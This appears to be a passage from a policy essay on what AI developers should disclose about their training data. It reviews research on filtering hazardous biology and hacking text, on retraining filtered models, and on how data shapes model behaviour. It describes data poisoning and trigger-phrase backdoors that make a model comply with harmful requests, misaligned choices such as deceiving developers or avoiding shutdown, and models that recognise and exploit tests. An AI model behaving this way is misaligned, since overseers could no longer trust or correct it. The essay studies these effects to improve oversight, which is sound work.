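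Shares should count every token used in training, including repeats. Otherwise a developer could train on a small virology collection ten times but count it only once. An independent examiner would also need to check the figures against the data.

The form does not break topics down by source, which is the combination that caused the fictional table's problems with its publishers. Analysts would therefore not learn that most of the text on computer security was synthetic. This is a real loss, because that fact might suggest that the developer had set out to improve the model's hacking skills. For the same reason, it is one of the facts a rival would most like to know.

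Developers can't report comparable shares of training text by topic unless they all use the same list of topics. Meta's category of "general knowledge" for Llama 3.1 could cover almost anything. Statistical agencies solved this problem for business data with the North American Industry Classification System, which gives every industry a code. Broad industries contain narrower ones, so an agency can publish the broad figure when the narrow one would reveal too much.

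WebOrganizer, which Wettig and colleagues released in 2025, is a good starting point for text. It sorts web pages into 24 topics, such as health, politics and software development, and separately into 24 formats, such as news articles and tutorials. Small classifiers do the sorting, so labelling a whole corpus should cost thousands of dollars rather than millions. Wettig and colleagues also used the topics to find mixtures that produced better models, which is a good reason to publish topic shares in bands rather than as exact figures.

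But WebOrganizer's topics are too broad for judging hazards. A page about hand-washing and one about making a virus more transmissible could both count as health. A taxonomy for disclosure would need subtopics under a few topics, such as virology under life sciences and software exploits under computer security. It would also need to work for languages other than English, and for books and scientific papers as well as web pages. Its maintainers should number its versions and revise it rarely, or the share of virology in a developer's data could appear to fall simply because the definition had changed.

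**Hazardous text.** In the example, the developer collected 12,000 billion tokens, of which a classifier flagged 3.6 billion, or 0.03%, as hazardous biology. After filtering, 60 million flagged tokens remained in the corpus of 10,000 billion, or 0.0006%. An analyst needs both figures. The first shows how much of this material the developer started with, and the second shows how much the model could learn from. Without the first, a low second figure could mean either that the filter worked well or that the developer never collected the material.

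These figures are comparable only if they are measured with the same classifier, but a developer that could download it could delete exactly what it flags and report a figure near zero. The body that runs the form could publish the classifier's name, version and error rates but withhold the program itself, or at least some of the documents used to test it, from developers. The body would then have to run the classifier on developers' data itself or through an auditor.

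Language shares need relatively little protection. Rounding them to one significant figure would still distinguish a 1% share of Korean from 0.01%, but would hide whether the English share was 57% or 63%. Developers of multilingual models might object that even rounded shares reveal which markets they are pursuing, but customers can usually learn that from the languages the product supports.

For synthetic text, the name of the model that generated it may be more useful than the amount, because analysts can test that model if it is available. If the model is unreleased, the form should at least list the closest released model.

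Post-training data needs its own part of the form because its size is a poor guide to its influence. A million examples of 1,000 tokens each add up to 1 billion tokens, or 0.01% of the fictional corpus. Yet they may shape how the model answers people more than any topic in the pretraining data does. In a single table for the whole corpus, rounding would hide them.

Sorting the examples by purpose would show what the developer was trying to teach. Possible categories include following instructions, refusing dangerous requests, solving problems with checkable answers, using tools, and matching the preferences of human raters. For the rater preference examples, the developer could also report how often raters chose the answer that agreed with the user. It could round that rate to the nearest 10%, which would still distinguish 50% from 80% and would reveal nothing about the questions or the answers.

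## Whether data figures predict hazardous knowledge

Asking developers how much hazardous text remained after filtering makes sense only if that amount predicts their models' hazardous knowledge. The evidence that it does is fairly good for facts but much weaker for skills such as hacking.

### How often a model has to see a fact

A model is more likely to recall a fact that appears in many of its training documents. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) showed this by counting the documents relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions. A document counted only if it mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, since a model can't learn who founded a city from a page that doesn't mention the founder. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of questions right when there were around 10 relevant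 documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The researchers also deleted the relevant documents for some questions and retrained a smaller model. Its accuracy on those questions fell, which suggests that the documents had caused the higher accuracy.

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues found a similar pattern in arithmetic in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022). Models calculated more accurately with numbers that were common in their training data. In some cases, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the rarest tenth.

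BLOOM's accuracy rose about 30 points with a thousandfold increase in documents about a fact, or roughly 10 points for each tenfold increase. If the same relationship holds for hazardous facts, a filter that removes half the documents about a fact would lower accuracy by about 3 points, and one that removes 99% would lower it by about 20. An analyst therefore needs to know whether hundreds or hundreds of thousands of documents remain, but not the exact number.

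Models can also learn from passages too short to make a document look hazardous. Rathi and Radford (2026) recall in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from short phrases scattered through English pages. A count of hazardous documents would miss such passages, so a count of hazardous tokens is safer.

### What happens when developers delete the text

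O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch, some with and some without text about dangerous biology. They used harmless facts closely related to biological threats as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion came in a separate stage, often called mid-training, in which developers give more weight to specialised and high-quality text.

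Their filter first searched each document for about 6,000 technical terms. Documents containing at least two of them went to a classifier, which checked whether they were about the unwanted topics. The strictest version skipped the classifier and deleted everything the word list caught, which was 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of mid-training documents. A weaker version used the classifier on the mid-training data and removed 4.96% of it. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the project, says that over 400 million documents were screened, so the strict filter deleted more than 30 million.

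The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions. Random guessing scores 25%, and the unfiltered model reached about 50%. But always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so a model can do well without knowing much biology. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

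The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. They scored lower than the unfiltered model on the cleaned-up multiple-choice questions, but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests of common sense, reading and subjects other than biology.

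Anthropic's filter had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before training a medium-sized model. Filtering lowered the model's score on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so filtering removed about a third of that margin. Scores for prose, code, general knowledge and natural science didn't drop significantly, though the results for mathematics were noisy.

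The reason Anthropic's filter did less is unclear. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred toward deleting too much, and Anthropic may have been more selective. But Chen and colleagues report the score above which their classifier deleted a document (0.939), not the share of text it deleted, so outsiders can't compare the two filters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that model cards often leave out how much data developers filtered, which makes precise comparisons difficult.

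Two studies from 2026 support the basic finding. Rathi and Radford used medical text as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, removing it from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they deleted whole documents, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. When they deleted individual medical tokens instead, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Both filters reduced scores on two medical exams to around chance.

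Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, did the same with models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They found that removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting those proteins but hardly changed their performance on others.

Both studies found that filtering makes more difference to larger models, but a larger filtered model can still be more capable than a smaller filtered one. When Maiwald and colleagues increased their models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered models' predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins improved by 0.196 on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation. The filtered models' predictions improved by 0.071, even though the filter was supposed to prevent them from doing this task. An analyst who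 knows how much hazardous text remains therefore also has to consider the model's size.

### How easily users can restore the knowledge

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further on material that was filtered out of its original training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training their filtered models on 24,453 documents about the biology they had removed, using each document twice for a total of 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models protected only by post-training methods.

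This is a large improvement on a weak starting point. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run would cost about $50 in chip time, and restoring their own largest protein model cost less than $80. O'Brien and colleagues accept that computation is a minor obstacle but think getting good data may be a real one. The project that assembled the 24,453 documents and the test questions spent over $200,000 on its datasets. For protein models, though, most of the relevant data is already public.

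Researchers also disagree about why the filtered models resisted retraining for so long. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that rescaling some of the unfiltered model's weights, without changing its answers, made it slower to retrain than a filtered one. If that is right, the amount of hazardous text left in a corpus is a better guide to how much hazardous knowledge a model has on release than to how hard it would be to teach it more.

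Filtering also does little to stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions whose answers appeared in the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when they could see the abstract. Circuit breaking helped to prevent this, but no defence worked when the researchers both trained the models further and gave them the abstracts.

A figure for hazardous text in the training data can't predict what a model will do with a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model with search access gives limited extra help to someone who wants to misuse it, because that person could use the search engine directly. This argument was reasonable for models that answered single questions, but it is less reassuring for agents that can find and combine dozens of papers.

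### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of a filter report

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with around 3 trillion parameters. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), the company didn't want an open model to push the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks, so it removed cyber-related material from the training corpus and the reinforcement learning tasks but kept general coding.

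Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had not set out to teach hacking. The ability grew as post-training expanded, and the company traced it to security content in the general mid-training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning.

Moonshot then compared the model with a version trained without these cuts. Its test asked the models to exploit real, recently disclosed software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

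| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

Removing the data clearly reduced the model's hacking ability. But without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have scored 57.2 points higher than its predecessor, K3, and the cuts reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The effect might look larger on a harder test, since the share of tasks the model failed doubled from 9.5% to 19%. The released model is still much better at hacking than K3.

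A filter report can show whether a developer tried to raise or lower a capability, but the capability's level also depends on the model's size, its other training and its general skill. An analyst who knew only that Moonshot had removed hacking data might have expected the new model to be less dangerous than the old one.

The effect was probably small because hacking depends more on skill with code than on rare facts. Someone who understands how a program manages memory already has much of the knowledge needed to see how it can fail, and Moonshot had good commercial reasons to keep teaching its model to program. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes it as an open question whether models can learn dangerous abilities from harmless data, and singles out hacking and cyber defence as hard to separate. Data figures should therefore predict knowledge of biology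 better than skill at cyberattacks.

The comparison would have been more useful if Moonshot had also published how much security text it removed. If it removed 99% and the model's score fell by only 9.5 points, filtering may be a poor defence against hacking. If it removed 60%, a better filter might lower the score much further. Maier suggests asking other developers for the same with-and-without comparison. This would be excellent evidence, but it requires training a second version of the model. Developers could save money by comparing small models, though the results might understate the effect on large ones.

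Direct tests measure the level of hazardous knowledge better than data figures do. For example, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3 on writing working exploits. But Bengio and colleagues warn that such tests have become less reliable because models more often recognise them and exploit loopholes in them. Data figures can act as a check on the results. If a large model trained on a great deal of advanced virology scored near chance on virology questions, an analyst would have good reason to distrust the score.

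### Which figures to ask for

The share of text a filter removed is a poor guide to the filter's effect, though it is one of the most obvious figures to publish. A high share can mean that the filter was thorough or merely crude. Maiwald and colleagues compared a filter that deleted 0.11% of their protein data with one that deleted 4.8%, or 42 times as many entries. At 650 million parameters, the broader filter had only about 1.6 times as much effect on the prediction of viral proteins. O'Brien and colleagues' word list removed 8.42% of pretraining documents, partly because keywords don't separate dangerous biology from ordinary biology. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that the two share vocabulary and concepts.

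What remains matters more. The number of times a model meets a hazardous document in one stage of training is roughly

E = N × h × m × k

where N is the number of documents the developer collected, h is the share that are hazardous, m is the filter's miss rate (the share of hazardous documents it fails to delete), and k is the average number of times training uses each one. The developer has to work this out separately for each stage. The share left after filtering is roughly h × m, so it leaves out both the size of the corpus and repetition.

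The miss rate is the hardest of these to measure. Developers and researchers often report a classifier's F1 score instead, which combines the share of hazardous documents it catches (its recall, R) with the share of flagged documents that are really hazardous (its precision, P):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Anthropic's chosen classifier had an F1 score of 0.94. If its precision was perfect, its recall was 0.94 / 1.06, or about 89%, and it missed about 11% of hazardous documents. If its recall was perfect, it missed none. Because the same F1 score is consistent with either miss rate, developers should publish the miss rate itself.

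Developers should also measure a filter's accuracy on real documents. Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on text an AI model had written for the purpose, and a larger model that followed written instructions scored best, at 0.96. When they added it as a second step in the filter, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the artificial documents were too different from real training data.

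Scores can also vary within a subject. When Maiwald and colleagues removed data on only some virus families, the models got worse mainly on those families. A filter with a low overall miss rate could still leave a model with good knowledge of one topic if most of its misses were on that topic.

The stage of training matters because developers use less data in later stages but choose it more carefully. *MiST* (2026), which describes a way to train models for cybersecurity, cites earlier research in which mid-training worked best when its data was closer to the intended subject than ordinary pretraining data is. The *MiST* method rewrites a small collection of expert-approved text in many forms. As with post-training data, a small amount of this material could make a real difference to a model's skill while hardly changing the hazardous share of the corpus. Developers should also count the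 hazardous tasks they use in reinforcement learning, because Moonshot traced part of its model's hacking ability to tasks, and a count of documents would not include them.

Current reports rarely give any of this. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how well the filter worked. More recently, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering pretraining data "for harmful content", but the content it lists is sexual material and personal information. It leaves detecting individual harms to future training. A reader who saw only the words "safety filtering" could easily assume that the developer had removed text about dangerous biology.

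### A small share of ten billion documents

Suppose a developer collects 10 billion documents, of which 3 million (0.03%) are hazardous. The developer filters the collection, then trains on each remaining document four times on average. The table shows what different filters would leave.

| Miss rate | Hazardous documents left | Share of the corpus | Uses in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 600,000 | 0.006% | 2,400,000 |
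| 2% | 60,000 | 0.0006% | 240,000 |
| 0.2% | 6,000 | 0.00006% | 24,000 |

A filter that catches 98% of hazardous documents can still leave 60,000 of them in the training data. That is only 0.0006% of all the documents, but it is more than twice the 24,453 that O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried to restore their models' knowledge.

The documents in that experiment were longer, so a comparison in tokens is fairer. *RedSage* (2026) built a cybersecurity corpus, mostly from web pages, with about 52 million documents and 46.8 billion tokens, an average of 900 each. At that length, the 60,000 documents would contain 54 million tokens. Over four passes, the model would train on 216 million tokens of hazardous text, about 70% as much as in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment. That is far too much to ignore, even though their experiment concentrated the material at the end of training, while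 here it would be spread among trillions of other tokens.

The effect on any one fact depends on how many of the documents state it. If one in 600 does, the model has 100 documents to learn it from. If accuracy rises with the number of documents as it did for BLOOM, the model would answer about 35% of questions about the fact correctly, compared with about 25% if the filter had missed only 0.2%. These are rough guesses for a newer model, which may well learn more from each document, but they show why a form should include the number of documents or tokens next to any percentage.

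### Whether the figures would help misusers

Publishing these figures could help someone with harmful intent find the open-weight model trained on the most hazardous text. Delaying publication wouldn't remove this risk, because the developer can't recall a model after people have downloaded it.

Researchers in this field already take such risks seriously. O'Brien and colleagues released their models but not the text they filtered out. Maiwald and colleagues acknowledged that showing how easily someone can undo a filter might be dangerous. They published the result because it showed the need for other safeguards, but withheld their models, filtered data and fine-tuning code.

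I think the extra risk from a rounded total is small, because misusers can test open-weight models themselves or compare published test scores. For example, Moonshot published its own model's score for exploiting software flaws alongside the higher score, 85.7%, of a rival open model from DeepSeek. A total would add little to this and could mislead, since K3.1 Pro hacks far better than its predecessor even after Moonshot removed the hacking data. Unlike misusers, analysts can combine the total with a confidential test or an audit.

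The risk is greater for biology, where developers may have good reasons not to publish detailed test results and where the amount of training text better predicts what a model knows. Developers can reduce the risk by disclosing ranges instead of exact figures. Suppose four open-weight models were trained on 20 million, 60 million, 90 million and 2 billion tokens of hazardous biology. With tenfold ranges, the first three would all be listed as 10 million to 100 million, so a misuser couldn't rank them. The fourth would be listed as 1 billion to 10 billion, so a misuser could still tell that it was trained on the most.

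An open-ended top range would help with this. If every developer above 100 million tokens reported only "over 100 million", a misuser couldn't tell the worst model from one just over the threshold. Analysts couldn't either, but any model in that range needs close testing anyway, and an auditor or regulator could see the exact figure. Misusers would still learn that the fourth model had more hazardous text than the others, because no published range can show that to everyone else and hide it from them.

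Detailed breakdowns are more dangerous than totals because a table of miss rates by subtopic or language would show someone trying to misuse the model which questions to ask and in which language. Developers should give the breakdowns to auditors and publish only a total for each broad field, such as biology or cybersecurity.

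## Whether data figures predict how a model behaves

The amount of training text about a subject predicts fairly well what a model knows about it, but the model's behaviour is harder to predict. A model trained on thousands of stories about lying machines will know a lot about them, but this could make it more or less likely to lie. Experiments show that training data shapes such tendencies, and that two models can behave very differently even if a table of data shares would look the same for both.

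### How pretraining text portrays AI

A typical corpus contains a lot of text about AI, including news reports about chatbots, research papers on deception and stories about machines that turn on their makers. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this text affects how a model acts when a prompt identifies it as an AI.

The researchers trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens each. The first version used ordinary text, mostly from the web. For the second, they removed documents about AI or sinister non-human minds, which made up 9.3% of the pretraining data, and replaced them with other text. The last two versions kept the ordinary text and added about 1% of synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. In one version the fictional AI chose badly, for instance by deceiving its developers, and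 in the other it chose well.

The researchers then gave each version of the model thousands of scenarios and asked it to choose between two actions in each. One action was always misaligned, meaning that it went against what the developers wanted but would help an AI keep its goals, gain resources or avoid being shut down. All four versions went through the same post-training, first on over two million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action.

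| Pretraining data | Before post-training | After post-training | After, when told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |

Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect, most of which lasted through post-training. The gap between that version and the ordinary one was 36 points before post-training and 22 to 29 points afterwards, depending on the instructions given with the questions. The effect extended to 1,503 questions with no matching synthetic documents, where the rate before post-training was 40% for the ordinary version and 6% for the other.

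The version trained on the most text portraying AI as dangerous behaved worst before post-training, but better than the ordinary version after it. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. If developers published only the share of their corpus that portrays AI as dangerous, an analyst could therefore misjudge how the model behaves after post-training.

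The result reversed when they added the same kind of text only at the end of training. With about 500 million tokens on badly behaved AI placed in the last 1% of training, the model chose the misaligned action 45.7% of the time after post-training, compared with 26.9% for the model trained on eleven times as many such tokens spread over the whole of training. Ranking these two models by their total number of such tokens would therefore put them in the wrong order.

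The form of the text also mattered. In a side experiment, the researchers added 880 million tokens of public-domain fiction rewritten to include a friendly AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. This had much less effect than the documents about high-stakes choices. An analyst would learn very little from a figure for "positive portrayals of AI" that combined the two.

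These are small models, and each version was trained only once. Their post-training left out the reinforcement learning that leading developers use, and a choice between two written options doesn't show what an agent would do with real tools. The experiment also included OLMo 3, an open model of about the same size made by other researchers. After its own post-training, OLMo 3 chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, almost as rarely as the version whose corpus portrayed AI as well-behaved. Other differences in training can evidently matter as much as how the corpus portrays AI.

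### The same text at a different time

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested timing more directly in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They wrote a constitution, a set of principles for how an AI assistant should behave. Another model used it to write first-person comments on about 10% of the pretraining documents, as if the future assistant were reacting to what it read. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training text.

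One model with 3 billion parameters trained on these comments throughout its 500 billion tokens. A second trained on them only in the final stage of pretraining, and a third never trained on them. All three then had the same post-training on 300,000 conversations.

The main test used moral dilemmas in which at least one option involved something like deception or seeking power. The researchers took the dilemmas from an existing benchmark, using only the 42.8% whose labels they found clearly correct. Before post-training, the model with comments throughout chose the risky option 2.8 percentage points less often than the model without any. After post-training, the gap was 18.2 points, so testing the base model would have given almost no sign of the later difference.

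The model that saw the comments only at the end did no better on the dilemmas than the one that never saw them, and about 19 points worse than the one that saw them throughout. But both models with comments were trained to predict exactly the same tokens, so the shares of their training data by topic, language or source would be identical.

This seems to conflict with Tice and colleagues' finding that adding text late worked well. The difference may be because their documents closely resembled the test questions, while the comments in this experiment were about ordinary web pages. Late comments did help Minder and colleagues' model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The best time to add such text may well depend on which behaviour a developer wants to change.

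The advantage on the dilemmas also depended on post-training. It appeared only when the post-training answers followed the same constitution and had the same voice as the comments. With ordinary answers to the same prompts, pretraining on the comments gave little benefit on this test. Islam and Zaman cite the study to argue that an account of post-training can't replace an account of pretraining. The study also supports the reverse, since nobody could have predicted the 18-point gap from the pretraining data alone.

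The effect of the comments may also depend on size. In a smaller version of the experiment, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the model trained with comments beat the one without them by only 2.2 points. A developer that tested its data on small models could have concluded that the comments were useless. Even at the larger size, the model without comments did best on dilemmas about accepting human correction, so an average score for "values" would hide a weakness that safety analysts care about.

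The form sketched earlier could cover much of this with one extra part about text that a developer wrote or selected to shape the assistant's character. The developer would give the amount used in each stage of training as a range spanning a factor of ten, and state whether post-training followed the same principles. An analyst would then know what to test and when the behaviour might have formed, but couldn't calculate a misalignment rate from this information.

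### Scoring a dataset before training

Developers can also use a model to estimate what a dataset would do to it. One method relies on persona vectors, which Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Each layer of a language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. A persona vector is a direction in those numbers that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. A developer can find one in three steps:

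1. It has the model answer the same questions under instructions that encourage the trait and under instructions that discourage it.
2. A second model checks the answers and discards those that don't follow the instructions.
3. The developer averages the activations for each set of answers and subtracts one average from the other.

Software can do all this from a plain description of the trait, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, needed only 100 answers for each set of instructions. Adding the vector to a model's activations while it writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

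To score a dataset, the developer compares the dataset's answers with the answers the model would have given to the same prompts. For a dataset of n examples, the score is

ΔP = (1/n) × Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) · v / |v|

Here v is the persona vector, aᵢ is the average activation for the dataset's answer to prompt i, and bᵢ is the average activation for the model's own answer. If the dataset's answers average 4 along the sycophancy vector and the model's own average 1.5, the score is 2.5, so training on that dataset should make the model more sycophantic. Runjin Chen and colleagues found that datasets with higher scores tended to shift the trait further.

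Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict the rate of a behaviour. Their method averages a model's activations over a dataset, multiplies the average by a chosen strength, and adds the result to the model's activations while the model answers test questions. The resulting behaviour is the forecast. They tested the method on Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model that gave unsafe answers to 40.75% of test prompts before any further training.

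| Dataset | Predicted unsafe rate | Actual unsafe rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless instructions, some about safety | 47.25% | 41.85% |
| Harmless instructions, none about safety | 52.10% | 44.85% |
| Secure code | 45.05% | 47.85% |
| Insecure code | 44.85% | 45.40% |

The method correctly predicted that all four datasets would make the model less safe, but it predicted the size of the change poorly. Its forecasts were off by 4.0 points on average, compared with 4.2 points for a forecast of no change. It also rated both instruction datasets as riskier than both code datasets, when the opposite was true.

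The method also predicted preferences poorly. One dataset raised the share of answers that named Ronald Reagan as the model's favourite leader from 9.4% to 98.4%, but the method predicted 22%. Another was supposed to make the model favour New York City. The method predicted a rise from 75.8% to 83%, but the actual rate fell to 3.4%.

The forecasts also depend heavily on the chosen strength. Wang and colleagues tried several strengths and reported the best result. For one instruction dataset, a strength of 2 gave a predicted unsafe rate of 52.1%, while a strength of 3 gave 1.1% because the model's answers had broken down. An auditor who hadn't trained the model yet would have no sure way to choose the right strength. For now, the method is better for warning of unsafe behavior than for estimating its rate, but it takes only about 450 seconds on one chip, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 for training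 this model.

A more successful method has an AI agent read the data. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave an agent datasets of 1,000 examples each and had it report patterns that might corrupt a model. A second step rated how strongly each dataset pushed towards a particular failure, such as deception, and towards bad behaviour in general. A simple statistical formula combined these ratings with how often the failure had appeared in earlier training runs and how often the target model already showed it.

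When a failure became more common in one case but not in another, the method gave the first case the higher probability about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best of the leading AI models that the researchers asked directly did so 65% of the time. The test was fairly demanding because the datasets were new to the method and the models were more capable than those it had learned from.

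However, all this evidence comes from small fine-tuning datasets and multiple-choice questions. The researchers also used their ratings to remove suspicious examples from a real set of conversations. Models trained on the rest usually did better on the multiple-choice test, but the benefit in longer conversations was unclear. Nobody has shown that such a method works for trillions of tokens of pretraining text or for reinforcement learning.

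### Whether a developer could publish such a score

Readers can't directly compare scores calculated from different models' activations, because each model arranges its activations differently. Someone who doesn't have the model therefore can't interpret a sycophancy score of 2.5.

The same training can also affect models differently. After Wang and colleagues trained models on data designed to make them favour pandas, Qwen3-14B named pandas as its favourite animal 30% of the time and Qwen2.5-32B did so 63.4% of the time. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that even the direction of the effect can differ between models. Training on harmless medical material before risky financial advice made the resulting misalignment worse in GPT-4.1, but in Seed-OSS-36B, an open-weight model, it protected against misalignment better than anything else the researchers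 tried.

To make scores comparable across developers, a statistical office could choose one open-weight model, calculate persona vectors for a dozen traits, and have every developer score its post-training data with that model. The scores would show how the data affects the shared model, not the developer's own. There is some evidence that they would still be useful, since Chen and colleagues found that the choice of dataset explained more of the variation in outcomes than the choice of model or the type of failure.

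A developer could instead calculate the vectors from an early copy of its own model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that usable vectors formed in OLMo 3 within the first 0.22% of pretraining and still worked on the model after post-training. But the early vectors pointed in a noticeably different direction from the final ones, so a score based on them would be rougher.

These scores have little commercial value to a rival, because they show that a dataset leans slightly towards flattery but not how to build the dataset. The greater risk is that developers game the scores, as they could with a hazardous-text classifier. The remedy is again for an outside body to keep some of the vectors secret and run the test itself.

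The AI agent that reads the data avoids the problem of incompatible activations, but it has to see the examples, so it would suit a confidential audit. An auditor could run it on each post-training dataset and publish the estimated probability of each failure, along with the method's record on past models. Others could later check whether the forecasts were right.

### Narrow flaws with broad effects

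*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates one of the main obstacles to predicting behaviour, which is that training on a narrow task can change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes argued that AI should rule over humans. When the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class, the effect disappeared.

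The important difference between the two datasets was whether the assistant was acting against the user's interests. A table of topics would not have shown this, because both datasets were about code. The number of examples with security flaws would not have shown it either, because it was the same in both. Insecure code is also not always the worse dataset, since secure code raised the unsafe rate more in Wang and colleagues' test.

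The useful figure would therefore be how often a behaviour appears in the data, such as the share of post-training examples in which the assistant deceives or harms the user. An outside body would have to measure it, because ordinary safety filters can miss such examples. Chen and colleagues deliberately built flawed datasets that got past an automated monitor. Their agent's rating of how strongly each dataset encouraged bad behaviour in general still correlated at 0.79 with the number of different failures that appeared after training.

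Good pretraining figures would provide no reassurance about emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues tested whether their documents about well-behaved AI protected models from it and found that they didn't. Tests on the finished model can also miss it, since *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found signs that some test questions reveal much more of it than others.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

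In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers developed the same preference, although the data contained no references to owls.

Human reviewers and AI models screened the 8,747 examples in Wang and colleagues' Reagan dataset to remove anything connected with Reagan. A keyword search found no remaining references, and neither did GPT-4o when the researchers asked it to judge the content. Yet training on the data made Qwen3-14B name Reagan as its favourite leader almost every time.

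No figure for topics, languages or toxic text would reveal such a trait. Publishing the whole dataset might not help either, since people and AI models had already checked it and found nothing wrong. The most useful fact would be the name of the model that wrote the data, because an analyst can ask that model about its favourite leader. This is a strong argument for the European template's question about synthetic data, one of the few places where a short answer in words is more informative than a percentage.

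But the name of a released model may not be enough. Cloud and colleagues gave their teachers new traits through instructions or extra training, so "GPT-4.1" would have been an accurate name for a teacher that behaved quite differently from the public version. The form should ask whether the developer gave the teacher special instructions or trained it further. If so, an auditor should be able to test that version.

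Developers should also state whether the teacher and student started from the same base model. The original experiments found that traits passed on most readily when the two shared a base model. Wang and colleagues cite later work in which traits also passed between different models, so having different base models would lower the concern but not remove it.

### A few hundred documents in a huge corpus

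Almost any published percentage is a poor guide to data poisoning. Souly and colleagues used about 250 documents, containing about 420,000 tokens, to teach models to produce gibberish. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about as well on the largest model, even though the share was more than 20 times smaller. It failed when they used only 100 documents.

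The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests, but planted examples in which the assistant complied if a trigger phrase followed the request. Whether the model learned to comply depended far more on the number of planted examples than on their share of the dataset. The model still refused when the phrase was missing, so an ordinary safety test would not have revealed the problem.

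Counts are clearly better than percentages here, but a developer can't publish a count of planted documents it hasn't found, and it would presumably have deleted any it had found. The sources and dates of collection would be more useful. If someone later discovered planted text on a website, analysts could work out which models had trained on pages collected from that site while the text was there. An attacker could use the same list to choose a target, so developers might disclose the small, editable sites only to auditors.

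The timing of exposure also matters. A related attack gradually weakened when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, though how fast depended on how they had mixed in the planted documents. An auditor who knew when a suspect source entered training would have some idea whether its effect had survived.

### Toxic text that made correction easier

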